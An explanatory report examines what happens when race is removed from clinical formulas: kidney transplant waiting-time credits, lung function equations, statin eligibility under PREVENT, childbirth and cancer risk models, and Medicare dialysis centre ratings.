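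HCPLive reports that 21,119 people regained waiting time for a kidney transplant. The median gain was 1.7 years, half of them gained between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and one person gained 21.2 years. The transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (uncertainty range 3.5 to 7.0) and did not change significantly among everyone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* reports that 7,484 of the people credited with time received a kidney during the study, though some of them would have received one anyway.

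After the jump, the rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month. At that pace, the fall would take more than four years to cancel the jump. The rate fell just as fast among candidates of other races, according to HealthDay (2026), so the likelier cause is something that affected the whole list, such as the number of kidneys per candidate. A one-time credit would produce a jump and no further rise, but it wouldn't explain the fall. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the policy had repaid "a historical debt of inequity" and that getting onto the list remained the challenge.

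The finding that other groups lost nothing may depend on the growing supply of kidneys. With a fixed supply, moving some patients up the queue would have left fewer kidneys for others. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024), an official count, compares the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it. Total transplants rose from 49,296 to 54,621, and the share going to Black recipients rose from 28.4 to 30.2 percent. Had the total stayed the same, that shift would have meant about 890 fewer kidneys for everyone else. Instead, other groups together received 2,830 more. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, reports that Khazanchi himself gave the growing supply as a possible reason why nobody else lost out.

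Li's report also contains a warning against crediting the policies with every improvement. It gives the chance of a transplant from a dead donor within a year of joining the list:

| Group | Joined in the year before the ban | Joined in the year after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | +3.2 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | +3.3 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | +1.2 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | +0.9 |

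Asian candidates gained as much as Black candidates, although the old equations never adjusted Asian candidates' results. This measure alone therefore can't separate the effect of removing race from whatever helped Asian candidates. Khazanchi's data are much better evidence because they show a sudden jump at the date of the correction, and only among Black candidates. Lyden and colleagues reached the same conclusion with 166,099 candidates after adjusting for age, diagnosis, time on dialysis and other differences. They found no such benefit in deaths on the waiting list, which fell among both Black and other candidates.

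### Finding the patients by recorded race

Hospitals had to use race again to undo the harm of the race term. OPTN gives each transplant programme a data file called "Current Waitlisted African American Candidates", and staff search those patients' old medical records for a kidney function result that the multiplier pushed above 20. A race-blind repair would not have worked, because a patient with a result of 18 before the multiplier lost waiting time only if a clinic had recorded her as Black.

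The repair poses a difficulty for Benthall and Haynes, who object to racial categories even in efforts against racism. The hospitals can use the column without any theory of race, since "Black" here identifies people to whom laboratories may have applied a multiplier. This meaning is close to the heading Kaplan's view suggests, "treated as Black by this office". Using the column also had a measured benefit, while nobody has measured any resulting increase in racial belief.

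Staff use recorded race only to decide whose files to review. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed the 274 patients on the hospital's list. By the time staff reviewed their cases, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Another 104 had no usable laboratory result in the hospital's system, often because the surviving tests dated from after they had started dialysis. The other 109 were credited with additional waiting time, a median of 1.7 years and a mean of 2.7. In similar studies at other hospitals, 26 to 54 percent of the patients identified received additional time.

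The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates nationally received any waiting time back. Some had not known they had kidney disease until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test results to correct. Others may have been listed at hospitals with too few staff to search other clinics' records. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy favours people who had consistent access to care and may be making some inequities a little worse. A Black patient who saw a doctor regularly could get years back, while one who reached hospital only as an emergency got nothing, because the policy corrected only the delays caused by the formula.

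Patients can also be missed when their records disagree about race. If a laboratory applied the multiplier to a woman whom her transplant hospital later listed only as Hispanic, her name would not be in the file. Such disagreements are common for Hispanic Americans, so a few of these cases are likely, though nobody seems to have counted them.

### Lung function and the meaning of normal

Removing race from lung test calculations can help a patient in one setting and harm him in another. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. Doctors compare the result with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and usually treat anything under 80 percent of that amount as a sign of impairment.

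For most of the history of spirometry, the amount of air a patient was expected to exhale depended partly on race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek et al., 2025) traces this to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who measured enslaved Black people and free white people in the nineteenth century. He found the Black group's lung function to be about 20 percent lower and took this as evidence that Black people were suited to slavery. The mathematician Kelly Miller attacked such claims about racial traits, with little effect. In 1974 researchers compared Black and white asbestos workers without properly accounting for their living conditions and reported a gap of 13 percent. Manufacturers built a modified version of this figure into spirometers around the world.

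In 2023 the main American and European lung societies endorsed equations without race, which in effect average the predicted values for the different groups. Suppose the old equations predicted 3.4 litres for a white man and 3.0 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, and the new ones predict 3.2 litres for both. The table shows two possible results as a percentage of the predicted value.

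| Air blown out | Black man, old equation | White man, old equation | Either man, new equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 litres | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| 2.65 litres | 88% | 78% | 83% |

Under race-neutral lung function equations, a Black man who exhales 2.50 litres now counts as impaired when he didn't before, while a white man who exhales 2.65 litres no longer does. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the new equations identified signs of restriction, a reduced lung volume, in nearly 40 percent more Black patients. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports that at a clinic serving poorer patients, fewer Black patients and more white and Hispanic patients had normal results under the new equations. Technicians at that clinic sometimes guessed a patient's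 race, so under a race-based equation their guess could determine which results counted as normal.

An impaired result can bring treatment, a higher place on a transplant list or money. Horsfall and colleagues cite an estimate that eligibility for compensation would roughly double among Black adults and fall by a quarter among white adults. Annual disability payments are projected to rise by more than $1 billion for Black American veterans and fall by about half a billion for white ones. Mass General Brigham reports that doctors have persuaded the American Medical Association to change its guides to rating impairment, which often determine workers' compensation. The effect on transplants is small by comparison. Horsfall and colleagues report that the wait is predicted to be 4.3 days shorter for Asian and Black candidates and 1.1 days longer for white and Hispanic ones.

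But the same result can also keep people from jobs and treatment. Fire departments reject applicants who score too low on lung tests, so the new equations would disqualify more Black applicants and fewer white ones. Surgeons are reluctant to remove part of a lung from someone whose lung function already seems low. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical lung cancer cases, the share of Black patients referred for surgery fell from 79 to 53 percent under the race-neutral equations. For some such patients, surgery is the best chance of a cure.

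The switch to race-neutral lung function equations gives surgeons no good reason for such a large change in whom they operate on. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, race-adjusted equations predict complications after surgery no better than race-neutral ones. A patient exhales the same volume of air whichever equation is used, but the predicted value it is compared with differs. A surgeon who keeps the old cut-off after switching equations will therefore turn away people whose risk has not changed. The sensible response is to reset the cut-off using earlier patients' outcomes, which a medical society can do without restoring the race term.

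### Heart risk and who loses statins

The race term in the kidney equations kept Black patients from care, but a race term in heart medicine could help them get it, because a higher predicted risk qualifies a patient for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Since 2013, American doctors had estimated a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke with the pooled cohort equations, which included Black race as an input. In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced PREVENT, a set of equations without race.

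In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) applied the old and new risk calculators to a nationally representative sample of 7,765 adults. If doctors kept offering statins at the old threshold, a risk of 7.5 percent, 14.3 million fewer Americans would be taking or eligible for them. Among Black adults, 9.9 percent would lose eligibility, compared with 8.0 percent of white adults. The team estimated that these losses, together with similar ones for blood pressure drugs, could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Harvard Medical School's *What Will the New Cardiovascular Risk Calculator Mean for Patients?* also reports a projected benefit of nearly 58,000 fewer new cases of diabetes, because statins slightly raise the risk of the disease.

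These losses cannot simply be attributed to the removal of race, because the developers changed much else at the same time. They used newer and far larger datasets, added kidney measures and set out to lower predictions that many doctors thought too high. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* confirms that the lower predictions were intentional. Among people with a valid estimate from both the old and new equations, average ten-year risk fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent. Diao and colleagues found that PREVENT's estimates were about 0.43 times the old ones overall, 0.41 times for Black adults and 0.44 times for Hispanic adults. At most a small part of the fall was therefore specific to Black patients.

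Other studies found the same pattern. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that eligibility fell 70 percent in one primary-care population, with the largest relative losses among younger, female and Black patients. The researchers used a version of PREVENT that includes a deprivation score for the patient's zip code, an example of the switch from personal category to place that Tang and colleagues recommend. Including the score lowered the predictions further in this population.

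Whether losing a prescription harms a patient depends on which equations are right. If the old ones exaggerated the risk, many people took a pill every day for little benefit. PREVENT performed well across racial groups in a test on more than 361,000 patients, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*. But even an accurate equation can leave too many people untreated if doctors use it with a treatment threshold chosen for an equation that overestimated risk. Lowering the threshold would restore treatment to both Black and white patients without adding race back to the equation.

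### Childbirth and cancer

An American calculator estimated the chance that a woman who had given birth by caesarean could deliver vaginally next time. It gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance than white women with the same history. A low estimate could lead a doctor to advise another caesarean, and if the woman follows that advice, the estimate is never tested. Horsfall and colleagues link the race term to unequal counselling and report that obstetricians had dropped it by 2021. They consider the change a promising way to improve fairness without losing accuracy. As with kidneys, a correction presented as biological steered patients away from an option they might have wanted.

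In the colorectal cancer study by Zink and colleagues, by contrast, removing race from the model lowered the Black share of the people in the top half of predicted risk from 74.4 percent to 66.1 percent. If a clinic screened only that half, fewer Black patients would be tested. The race term probably compensated in part for less reliable reports of family history from Black participants. This comparison of models doesn't count cancers that a clinic missed after changing its formula.

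### Dialysis ratings after Medicare stopped asking

In all these examples the patient's race stayed on file after the formula stopped using it. In July 2025 the federal agency that runs Medicare went further and stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms. Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin's War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements* identifies one of them as the form that staff complete for patients with kidney failure. Medicare uses this information to rate dialysis centres by their patients' deaths, and patients and doctors can use the ratings to choose a centre.

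A raw death rate would punish centres that take sicker patients. Medicare instead compares each centre's deaths with the number it would expect given its patients' age, illnesses and other characteristics, which until now included race:

rating ratio = actual deaths / expected deaths.

A ratio above 1 means more deaths than expected. Race matters here because Black dialysis patients in the United States, unexpectedly, have a lower recorded death rate than white patients. *Grand Challenge*, a paper on such survival paradoxes, cites federal figures of 187 deaths a year per 1,000 Black patients and 223 per 1,000 white patients, adjusted for age and other factors.

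Suppose that 35 percent of dialysis patients nationally are Black and the rest are white, and that two centres each have 1,000 patients and 210 deaths in a year.

| | Expected deaths, race included | Ratio | Expected deaths, race left out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre with 80% Black patients | 194 | 1.08 | 210 | 1.00 |
| Centre with 10% Black patients | 219 | 0.96 | 210 | 1.00 |

With race in the formula, the centre with mostly Black patients looks worse than average and the other looks better. Removing race makes them look the same, though nothing has changed at either centre.

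Kalli Koukounas Green and colleagues used records from 6,895 dialysis centres between 2017 and 2020 to simulate the real change, which removed race and ethnicity from mortality calculations. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that 27 percent of the centres with the highest shares of Black patients moved into a better category. So did nearly 22 percent of the centres with the most socially disadvantaged patients, while about 15 percent of centres with fewer such patients moved into a worse one. The gap between the two kinds of centre nearly disappeared. These results are a forecast from older data, because Medicare has not yet made clear how it will calculate future ratings.

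A patient could mistake the narrower gap for an improvement in care. Green warns that patients may choose a centre for its improved rating without knowing that only the model has changed. The researchers also point out that centres may use the ratings to decide where to invest in better care, and a centre that now looks average has less reason to invest.

The case for keeping race in the ratings is stronger because Black patients at these centres die less often than white patients. If they died more often, a formula that included race would expect more deaths among them, and centres could get good ratings despite treating them poorly. This formula expected fewer deaths, so it held centres with many Black patients to a higher standard. Without race in the formula, a centre can get a better rating just because its patients tend to survive longer.

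Still, the term may not describe anything about Black patients themselves. Surgeons tend to choose the healthier dialysis patients for transplants. If white patients get kidneys sooner, the white patients who stay on dialysis will be sicker as a group, and Black patients will seem to do better by comparison. *Do outcomes after kidney transplantation differ for black patients* cites a study of 1.33 million American patients that fits this account. Black patients had 16 percent lower mortality overall, but once the researchers accounted for transplants, those under 50 had higher mortality than white patients of the same age. Transplants can't explain the whole difference, and *Black ethnicity predicts better survival on dialysis despite greater deprivation and co-morbidity* reports the same paradox in Britain. To the extent that transplants do explain it, the race term in the ratings reflects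 unequal access to transplants, which the kidney multiplier helped to create.

### What the term stood for and where the score led

The differences between these cases come largely from what the race term stood for in each formula and whether a higher result made care easier or harder to get.

| Calculation | What the race term stood for | What a higher result meant | Effect on Black patients of removing race |
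|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | A gap in average creatinine, explained as muscle | Healthier kidneys, so a later start on the transplant list | More waiting time and more transplants |
| Lung function | A gap in average lung capacity, explained as inborn | Healthier lungs, so less compensation but more access to surgery and some jobs | More diagnoses and payments, possibly fewer operations and jobs |
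| Heart risk | Past differences in rates of heart disease | Higher risk, so a statin | Slightly larger losses than for white patients, mostly from other changes |
| Colorectal cancer risk | Partly, family history that participants under-reported | Higher risk, so screening | Fewer people flagged |
| Dialysis ratings | Lower recorded deaths on dialysis | More deaths than expected, so a poorer rating for the centre | No direct change in care, but less warning about some centres |

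The case for removing race is strongest for kidney function, because the supposed difference in muscle was a poor reason for the multiplier, and the multiplier kept Black patients from scarce transplants. Even here, the benefit depends on the decision. Removing the multiplier lowers a Black person's eGFR, which brings a transplant closer but can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or reject someone as a living kidney donor.

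When the race term stands in for missing information, as in the cancer model, removing it harms patients unless someone collects that information. When a score is compared with a fixed threshold, as with the lung and statin scores, much of the harm comes from the threshold, which a guideline committee can change. A federal review of the evidence concluded in 2024 that the balance of benefit and risk depends heavily on the clinical setting. Horsfall and colleagues also describe guidance from a panel of 14 experts, who distinguish decisions that a patient and doctor make together from decisions about allocating limited resources. When a patient and doctor are deciding on a biopsy, for example, the main worry is that the prediction is less accurate for one group. When kidneys or other limited resources are being allocated, even an accurate prediction can distribute treatment unfairly.

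The kidney and dialysis cases also differ in what officials removed. The transplant network took race out of the calculation but kept it in patients' records, so hospitals knew whose old results to check and Khazanchi's team could count who benefited. Medicare stopped recording race on the form, so researchers will need another source of racial data to find out whether its new ratings are too high for centres with many Black patients.
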